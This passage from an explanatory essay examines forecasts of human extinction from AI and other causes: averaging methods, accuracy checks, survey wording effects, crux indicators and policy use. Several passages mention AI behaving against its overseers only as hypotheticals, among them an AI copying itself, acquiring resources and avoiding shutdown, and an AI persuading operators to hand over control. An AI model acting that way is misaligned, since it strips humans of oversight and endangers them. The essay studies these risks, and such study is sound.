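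People choose which questions to answer, which also affects all three summaries. In January 2025, the extinction question had almost 30 times as many forecasters as the AI question. lbiii's question was part of a Metaculus collection on AI risk, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to find it. Someone who thinks the idea is absurd might enter 0.1% or not answer. If such people don't answer, the mean and the median can both be higher than if they had, and no way of averaging the answers can recover the missing opinions.

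### From probabilities to expected deaths

The choice between the mean and the median greatly changes the expected number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing nearly everyone implies 80 million expected deaths. A 19.1% chance implies about 1.5 billion, and the invented crowd's geometric mean of 5.2% about 415 million.

The strongest reason to use the mean here is that expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability of extinction. If a decision-maker thinks each of the 44 forecasters is equally likely to be right, there is a 28/44 chance that the expected number of deaths is 80 million, an 8/44 chance that it is 1.6 billion and an 8/44 chance that it is 6.5 billion. The average is about 1.5 billion, the same as the mean forecast gives. A person who used the median would plan as if the 16 more worried forecasters were certainly wrong.

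A participant in an online discussion gave a simpler example. One option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. Using the mean of their estimates, about 5%, the risky option is worth about 25 and is the better choice. Using the geometric mean, about 1%, it is worth only about 5. If the second expert lowered their estimate to one in a billion, the risky option would still be better using the mean, but practically worthless using the geometric mean. The participant thought it would be crazy to let one expert's extreme confidence decide the choice when the other expert thought the chance was 10%.

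But the decision-maker doesn't have to trust everyone equally. If each of the eight people at 81.5% counted for a tenth as much as anyone else, the mean would be 6.9%. If they didn't count at all, it would be 5.2%. Doubts about the most extreme answers are a reason to use a number below 19.1%, but not necessarily one as low as 1%. To get close to 1%, the decision-maker would also have to dismiss most of what the people at 20% believe.

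The main argument for the median is that a few answers can easily dominate the mean. The tournament's organisers used medians for their headline figures. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030, for example, was 0.0001%, but one of them gave 21.9% in the private first stage. Among 89 people, that one answer would add about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, roughly 2,500 times the median. A member of the organising team said the distribution was so far from a bell curve that even the standard deviation was a little misleading.

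The median is also easier to interpret as a description of opinion. If a journalist wants to know what a typical superforecaster believes, 1% by 2100 is a good answer, and a mean would be misleading. The mean forecast of the invented crowd was 19.1%, but only the eight people at 20% said anything close to that.

Some decisions need a different calculation. Suppose someone wants to know how long an institution will last, and two experts put its annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. These estimates imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the probabilities first would give about 20 years, and taking the geometric mean of the odds would give about 100. The safest method is to work out the consequence of each forecast separately and then average the consequences, giving more weight to more trusted forecasters.

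To see how much forecasters disagree, decision-makers need the individual forecasts, or at least a description of their spread. In the invented crowd of 44 people, the 10th percentile and the median are both 1%, while the 90th percentile is 81.5%. Someone who knows those percentiles and the size of the crowd can tell that a large minority strongly disagrees with the typical forecast, and can ask why before deciding how much weight to give the minority's forecasts.

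## How can a forecast be tested if its question never resolves?

Researchers can test extinction forecasts indirectly. They can check the forecasters' accuracy on shorter-term questions, look for contradictions between related forecasts, see whether rewording a question changes the answers, and search for earlier events that would change the forecasters' minds.

If humanity survives to 2100, that will reveal little about which extinction forecasts were better. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, which implies survival chances of 99% and 94%. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should, after seeing humanity survive, favour the lower one by only 51% to 49%.

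### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered AI progress, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

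Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
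| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on some climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

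The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of the various long-run risks. More accurate participants did not tend to give lower or higher forecasts, so their accuracy is no reason to trust the low extinction forecasts over the high ones.

The AI questions matter more here than the price of hydrogen, so the experts' lead on them is some reason to take the experts more seriously. However, the four results in the table are closely related, so they are more like one surprise about the speed of progress than four separate ones. A mathematics medal is also weak evidence on the groups' main disagreement, which was whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe.

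The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence that skill and views on risk are unrelated, because with so few questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.1, which is too small to detect reliably among 169 people.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which both rules tend to predict well. The no-change rule would always predict that humanity survives, so a good score on these questions doesn't show that someone can recognise a danger without precedent.

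The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare people's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the same people do well each time, their forecasts for 2100 will deserve more trust than they do now.

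### Accuracy over longer periods

Little is known about how well anyone forecasts decades ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check. For example, a 1964 forecast that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would arrive by 2000 included no definition of such machines. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a wrong forecast was a confident mistake or a reasonable guess.

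The best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, who made forecasts for one to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen less than he had assumed from the common claim that the study showed expert forecasts to be close to chance after five years. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023. According to the summary by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat a simple extrapolation of past rates on at least some types of question, but were much less accurate than when forecasting up to two years ahead.

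niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, compared more than 90,000 forecasts from Metaculus and PredictionBook, another forecasting website. On any one question, forecasts generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. But questions that took longer to resolve did not get worse forecasts than questions that resolved quickly. The correlation between a question's length and its Brier score was −0.01 on Metaculus and −0.05 on PredictionBook, so the longer questions did very slightly better, if anything.

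Forecasts may still become less accurate over longer periods. People may choose easier subjects when they write long-range questions, and the data covered at most ten years. niplav warns that a slowly changing system can be easy to predict for a few years and almost random over decades. He also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing, but the results ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years depending on the method, so these data cannot settle the question.

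*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions with a Brier score for forecasts made five years before the outcome. In one forum user's tally, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.112 a month before resolution, 0.145 a year before and 0.278 five years before. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the five-year average, but two or three surprises among eight questions could produce that average.

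Forecasters on both sites also tended to overestimate the chance of Yes, and *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that this bias seemed to grow with the time to resolution. If the same bias affected forecasts of extinction by 2100, the true risk would be lower than forecast. But some of the bias may come from impatient forecasters hoping for early points, whereas the scoring of extinction questions encourages forecasts that are too low.

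### Do related forecasts agree?

Contradictions between forecasts can reveal mistakes without anyone waiting for an outcome. For example, the chance of extinction should roughly equal the chance of near extinction multiplied by the chance that near extinction leads to extinction.

A forecast that never resolves can be checked against related forecasts, and on Metaculus these sometimes agree. Forecasts on the Ragnarök questions put the chance of near extinction at 3.7%, and 44 users gave a 22% chance of extinction if the population fell below 400 million. Multiplying the two gives 0.8%, close to the 1% that users gave when asked about extinction directly.

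The ordinary community prediction is less consistent. It once implied a 12.16% chance of near extinction, while the median for extinction was 0.3%. These figures agree only if a near extinction has about a 1 in 40 chance of killing everyone, but the 44 users who answered that question directly put the chance above 1 in 5.

Another mismatch involves artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI arrives, and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. If AGI arrives by 2095, those five years end by 2100. Someone who thought the danger was the same whenever AGI arrived could therefore hold both views only if they gave AGI at most a 50% chance of arriving by 2095. A year later, the forecast for five years after AGI had fallen to 1%, which removes this mismatch.

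Metaculus also has forecasts of existential catastrophe for different AGI arrival dates, ranging from 9.3% to 50%. These can be consistent with a 1% chance of extinction, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. But if AGI were certain to arrive this century and the risk were 9.3%, a 1% chance of extinction would mean that almost nine in ten such catastrophes left somebody alive, which is a strong opinion.

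Different people answered these Metaculus questions at different times, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. A mismatch would be more serious if the same people had answered both questions. In that case, the group's median for a broad event could be lower than its median for a narrower one only if at least one person had mistakenly given the broad event a lower probability.

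Even perfect consistency among a forecaster's answers would be limited evidence that they are accurate. A forecaster who gives every disaster a one in a billion chance is consistent, and so is one who gives extinction a 90% chance and every broader category of disaster 95%.

### A survey of AI researchers

AI researchers rated disaster from AI by one route as more likely than disaster from AI in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those contacted. In autumn 2023 they answered questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than extinction alone. The wording of the cause varied between questions.

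| What would cause the disaster | Median | Mean | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

AI advances could cause a disaster if people lose control of an advanced AI system and it destroys them, but they could also cause one in other ways, such as by helping terrorists make a weapon. The chance of disaster from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the chance of disaster from AI advances in general.

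No researcher saw more than one of these wordings, so nobody contradicted themselves by giving 5% and then 10%. But Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions on average. Their mean answers differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, and chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The much smaller 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for these two wordings.

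Many people choose round numbers, so the doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Among those who saw the question about losing control, 51.4% gave at least 10%, compared with 41.2% for the wording with the lowest result. That difference of about one person in ten was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Naming a specific route to disaster may simply make disaster easier to imagine.

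A better example of inconsistency comes from answers given by the same group of people. Nearly all of the researchers also answered a question that assumed AI could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They had to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects, and on average they gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Assuming such powerful AI exists should make a disaster more likely, yet the mean answers to the direct questions, which did not assume it, were higher, between 14% and 19%. Some people may not have considered disempowerment extremely bad, but having to leave room for good outcomes within the 100% probably also lowered the 9% average.

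Answers about timing varied even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for all *occupations* the date was 2116. The date for an even chance of machines doing all tasks was 17 years away when researchers named a year for a fixed probability, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence that even the average answers are not an accurate guide to the future, though they still consider AI researchers among the best people to ask.

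At a public event at Harvard University, the median answer to an adapted version of the "future AI advances" question was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% to factors including an audience that chose to attend, the addition of the word "unimpeded", answers in ranges, and two more years of AI progress. Because these all changed at once, nobody can tell how much the wording mattered.

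Language models agree with one another much more closely than the researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them the original question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers. But Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Asking more models with the same training data would add almost no evidence about the risk.

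### Percentages and odds

In the tournament's survey of the public, estimates of the probability of extinction fell sharply when people saw a list of mostly rare events and answered in odds. The 912 college graduates had first answered in percentages. In the follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing examples such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

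| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | The same median as odds | Median in the follow-up | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The low answers are also hard to accept. The public's new figure for all causes combined was 600 times lower than the 0.004% (one in 25,000) that tournament participants gave for natural causes alone. The experts may have greatly overestimated the natural risk, but more likely the examples and the new format made the public's estimates too low.

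*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three earlier experiments that help separate the effect of asking for odds from the effect of showing example risks. People gave very different estimates for the same rare hazards when they answered as "1 in x" and as "x in 100,000". Seeing the probabilities of other risks reduced gross overestimates of rare events, but the experiments found no evidence that it made a person's answers on different scales agree better. The odds format and the examples may therefore both have lowered the tournament survey's answers.

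A reader of the tournament announcement suggested that 0.1% sounds low while "one in a thousand" sounds high, though they are the same number. Someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" might then write 0.1% on one form and one in a million on another. Another reader wanted a new experiment that showed people the rare examples as percentages, or used odds with only fairly common examples. That would be a good way to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples.

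Public surveys can give very different medians even when the question stays the same. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, about the chance of extinction within 50 years. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that two samples of more than 200 people saw identical wording, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, or one in ten million. The means across his surveys stayed between 11% and 18%. This could happen if roughly half the public says "practically zero" and the other half says 1% or more, because a few people can then move the median from one group to the other.

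Greenberg let people choose from 18 answers, six of them below 1%. In 2018, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* instead had 395 people type a percentage. For extinction within 50 years, 34% of them entered zero and only 5% entered something between zero and 1%. People probably rounded to whole numbers, since it's unlikely that so many thought extinction impossible and so few thought it merely very improbable. In an older survey of 2,073 people in four countries, the lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance".

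How strongly these effects apply to experts and superforecasters is unknown. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them, and note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so more examples might not lower their answers much. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced further work on methods for forecasting low probabilities. Forum users have suggested asking people to choose an order of magnitude first, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and then narrow it down. They also suggested showing people what their answers imply. For instance, someone who gives 1% to extinction from any pandemic and 0.8% to extinction from a natural one would be told that their answers attribute four-fifths of the risk to natural pandemics.

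### Indicators before 2030

Forecasters who disagree about 2100 may still agree on which earlier events would change their minds. In the eight-week follow-up to the tournament, participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such events, which they called cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising questions and roughly an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 would be if the event happened.

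A useful crux has to be both persuasive and likely enough to matter. A robot army seizing a capital city would change nearly everyone's mind, but if the chance of that by 2030 is one in a million, people will probably learn nothing by watching for it.

An invented example shows how a crux can narrow a disagreement. A concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%.

| | Chance of the event by 2030 | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
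|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Each person's numbers are consistent. For example, 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 25%. Their forecasts are 24 percentage points apart now, and the gap will grow to 29.5 points if the event happens or shrink to 9.5 if it doesn't. The concerned forecaster expects an average gap of 21.5 points, thinking the sceptic will probably have to become more worried. The sceptic expects an average gap of only 11.5 points, thinking the concerned forecaster will probably have to become less worried.

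The two forecasters expect to move closer only because they disagree about how likely the event is. If they gave it the same probability, and the concerned forecaster would remain the more worried one whether or not it happened, the expected gap would still be 24 points, even though the evidence could change both forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues also found some questions that would be expected to push the groups further apart.

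The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, about 5%. Sceptics were generally unconvinced by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration of such abilities would worry them more. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

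Few other indicators mattered much to both groups. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or an AI causing harm in an attempt to gain power. Many of AI's ordinary abilities and its near-term effects on the economy, which often dominate public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

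A deadline of 2030 may be too early. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Someone who expects the decisive changes four centuries from now has little reason to revise their view of AI because of events in the next few years. But the 5% also depends on the questions this small group found, and there may be a better one.

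News can also change forecasts in ways nobody planned to measure. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mainly treat such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. But opinions could also change because group members defer to one another, and then even a large shift in the forecasts would not be new evidence about the danger.

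## Should decisions rest on these forecasts?

Extinction forecasts can support a decision that would be the same whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. They are a poor basis for a decision that depends on which figure is right, because nobody can yet show which forecasters to believe. Some critics go further and want governments to ignore the forecasts.

### The case against

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept forecasting as research and as a tool for private companies, but object to governments using it to limit people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. A government that does this owes the public an explanation, and a probability alone is not an explanation. If two strangers announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone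 would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three justifications a forecaster could offer (past cases, a theory or personal judgement) and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have suggested reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

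This is a good reason to distrust any particular number, but it applies to low numbers as much as high ones. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Scott Alexander, 2023) gives two conflicting reference classes. Humans have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But in human evolution, a more intelligent species has followed an earlier one about a dozen times, and by Alexander's count it wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Someone who rejects both comparisons still has to decide how worried to be.

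Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far weaker than those used for asteroids, and the result does not address whether people would lose control of the AI.

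But a government that prepared only for dangers explained by a good theory would neglect nuclear war, because no theory predicts what political leaders will do. It would still watch for asteroids, although the tournament's forecasters considered extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments have good reasons to prevent nuclear war even without an estimate of its probability. Lacking a theory is therefore a poor reason to do nothing, but this doesn't prove that numerical forecasts help.

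That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave AI between a 0.25% and a 12% chance of causing extinction by 2100. A quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave practically zero. The participants' written explanations contained a lot of speculation. Some imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cooling the planet so computers would run faster. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

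A figure such as 0.38% looks more exact than it is, and giving a range would be more honest. But words alone can be even more misleading. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for somebody whose figure was about a thousand times lower, and they take the episode as evidence that people interpret numbers too differently for the numbers to be useful. Yet if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have known that she thought disaster was that likely.

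### Whose guesses to trust

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of accurate forecasts can't justify trusting someone's judgement about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from zero to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that they answer 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Researchers would need around a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better log score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

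These numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, and every true probability were below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough with the log score. A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance, as a forecaster says, there is only a 5% chance that none will happen. Researchers can detect a habit of overestimating rare events this way, but they would need far more questions about such events than the tournament asked. Even then, someone who was accurate about rare coups and earthquakes might be wrong about extinction.

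Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors overstate the risk. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible for the tournament's experts, many of whom had links to effective altruism, but less so for its superforecasters, few of whom did. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the log score heavily penalizes forecasters who give almost no chance to an event that then happens, which could encourage high answers. On an extinction question, the incentive is to give low answers, because forecasters can be scored only if humanity survives.

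### Uncertainty does not make a danger small

The "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" is Alexander's name for the argument that we have no idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. He was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander asks the reader to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. We would have no reference class or theory for predicting what it would do, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. Listing 100 things the aliens might do, only one of which is to kill everybody, would not show that the chance of extinction is 1%.

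Alexander's rule is to assign 50% to a statement one knows nothing about. This rule can't work for disasters in general, because AI, a pandemic and nuclear war can't each have a 50% chance of being the one thing that kills everyone. He reached his 33% estimate for AI by thinking about the arguments.

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* points out that whether uncertainty should raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk depends on what a person expects by default. Someone who thinks AI will be safe unless several unusual things all go wrong should lower their estimate if they doubt that all of them will. But doubt should raise the estimate of someone who thinks AI will be deadly unless its developers solve a difficult problem, because the developers may fail. Two people who agree about how hard the future is to predict can therefore give estimates of 10%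 and 90%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, while people who oppose restrictions do not. They don't claim that everything will be fine. Their principle is about government, and it is more persuasive for a ban on open models than for a research grant. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they have to defend that claim. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of it if the subject is so uncertain.

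### The case for stating probabilities

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger answers such doubts by saying that policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Rodriguez observed that someone who calls the risk from AI "high" could mean 2% or 40%. With published forecasts as a starting point, a politician can say that she is much less worried than the tournament's experts, and then explain what she thinks they got wrong.

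The forecasts can serve this purpose even if they are inaccurate, and Karger admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He also partly agrees with people who doubt that forecasting is useful. Weather forecasts have clearly saved lives, but he sees less evidence for the value of personal judgements about geopolitics. An official will find it harder to act on an unexplained number from people recruited online than on analysts' descriptions of what might cause the event. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want forecasters to explain their evidence, and praise the tournament for its transparency. The remaining disagreement is about whether the number adds anything to the explanation.

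In April 2026, a former top-ranked Manifold trader argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no clear case of it improving a decision. The trader contrasted this with hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. The trader thinks forecasting persists because it is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work, even when a player has only corrected a market price from 57% to 53%.

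Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in a *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). He said the institute had influenced AI companies' policies on developing more capable systems and had advised senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't publish the details. He did give one example, in which two findings from the tournament helped persuade the funder Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests of AI systems. Participants expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests did not explain why participants disagreed about AI's effects.

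That is a real decision, but it did not depend on the probability of extinction. When a commenter called the superforecasters' extinction estimate ludicrous and worried that it was making companies' policies worse, Rosenberg replied that the institute's work in this area had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks from AI. Outsiders can't judge the confidential examples or tell whether the advice helped or harmed. Rosenberg says the impact of forecasting research is far from what he had hoped. He was also disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

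### Levels, rankings, trends and scenarios

Errors in these forecasts matter most when a decision depends on the absolute level of risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, one user described using market prices for nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating a venue called Lighthaven and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. Another reader warned that such prices run low because traders don't expect to collect after the end of the world, and guessed that the destruction of one major city would lead to general collapse at least a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 4% chance of a nuclear attack on a city would give a break-even price of only about 3%. Someone who planned to leave at a 4% risk would therefore need to leave when the market reached about 3%.

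Errors do not cancel out in the absolute level of a forecast, which depends on the wording of the question, the choice of average and the forecasters' general pessimism. A community forecast can also rest on less research than the number of forecasters suggests. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes Linch, a forecaster who believed that one of their own comments had "arguably changed the community's estimates by ~10%", though Linch did not think the comment was very insightful. Forecasters should change their minds when they read a good argument, but if they had all researched the question carefully, one ordinary comment would probably not have moved their estimates so far.

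It is safer to base decisions on the ranking of dangers than on the estimates themselves, because multiplying every estimate by the same number doesn't change the order. Superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war. AI experts gave 3% for AI and nuclear experts gave 0.55% for nuclear war, both seven to eight times higher than the superforecasters' figures. But both sets of estimates make AI a little over five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A general tendency to see the world as fragile would largely cancel out of this comparison, because it would raise both estimates.

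A mistake about only one danger could change the ranking. If superforecasters overestimated only the risk from AI, by a factor of ten, the correct figure would be 0.038% and nuclear war would rank first. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI, the top-ranked danger, and least about nuclear war. A ranking also doesn't show where money would do the most good, since the largest risk may be the hardest to reduce.

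Comparing forecasts on the same question over time cancels out errors that stay constant. Karger compares this with the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. On Metaculus's question about extinction by 2100, NunoSempere recorded a mean of 8% in July 2019 and 7% in about March 2021, with a median of 1% both times. The definition of extinction and the scoring rules stayed the same, so they are unlikely to explain the fall in the mean.

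The fall from 8% to 7% may still have nothing to do with the danger. If one forecaster in a hundred had changed their answer from 99% to zero, the mean would have dropped by about a point. Different people may also have answered each time. Even with no news, the forecast should decline slowly as 2100 approaches, though less than two years of survival would account for only about 0.2 points. Asking the same people each time would remove the effect of new arrivals, but it wouldn't show how biased their forecasts were. Economists can measure that bias for inflation by comparing old forecasts with actual inflation, but nobody can do the same for extinction.

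People can also compare their own answers under two scenarios. In the follow-up to the tournament, the sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%. Karger said they would raise this to 1% if a group like METR found that an AI could survive and spread on its own. If the sceptics underestimate both risks by the same factor, they are still right that the finding should increase the risk tenfold, but they understate the increase in percentage points. If the true risks were ten times higher, the increase would be nine points rather than 0.9.

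A scenario can also differ from the present in more ways than its description mentions. A finding by METR would reveal a danger that already existed, so banning METR's tests would make nobody safer. Similarly, in LEAP's scenarios, a world with rapid AI progress might also have different laws and more international conflict than one with slow progress. To choose a policy, a government needs forecasts for two worlds that differ only in that policy and its effects.

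Rosenberg says that forecasts of this kind, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, are often the most helpful to decision-makers. But they are hard to define for AI. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies make their systems more controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Forecasters asked about a world "without safeguards" may therefore imagine very different worlds.

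### An illustration with two safeguards

Suppose a country can buy a safeguard that would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever the risk is. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). If the risk is 1%, the safeguard lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 per person. If the risk is 0.1%, the safeguard is worth $1,000 per person. The table shows the result for two equally effective safeguards, one cheap and one expensive.

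| Cost per person | Net benefit if the risk is 1% | Net benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | +$9,700 | +$700 | 0.03% |
| $3,000 | +$7,000 | −$2,000 | 0.3% |

The country should buy the cheap safeguard at either level of risk, so it doesn't need to settle the argument between forecasters before doing so. The expensive safeguard is worth buying at 1% but not at 0.1%. For AI, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is just high enough to justify it, but the median of 0.088% among those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts is too low.

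The assumption that the safeguard reduces the risk by a tenth matters just as much. If it reduced the risk by only a hundredth, both break-even figures would be ten times higher, and even the cheap safeguard would not be worth buying at 0.1%. A better estimate of how well the safeguard works could therefore be more useful than another survey about the probability of extinction.

Jones asks a similar question about the whole economy, which is how much of its income a country should spend each year for a decade to reduce a one-time risk from AI. It follows from his equations that spending anything is worthwhile only if

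−*T* × ln(1 − *ξ*) × *W* > 1

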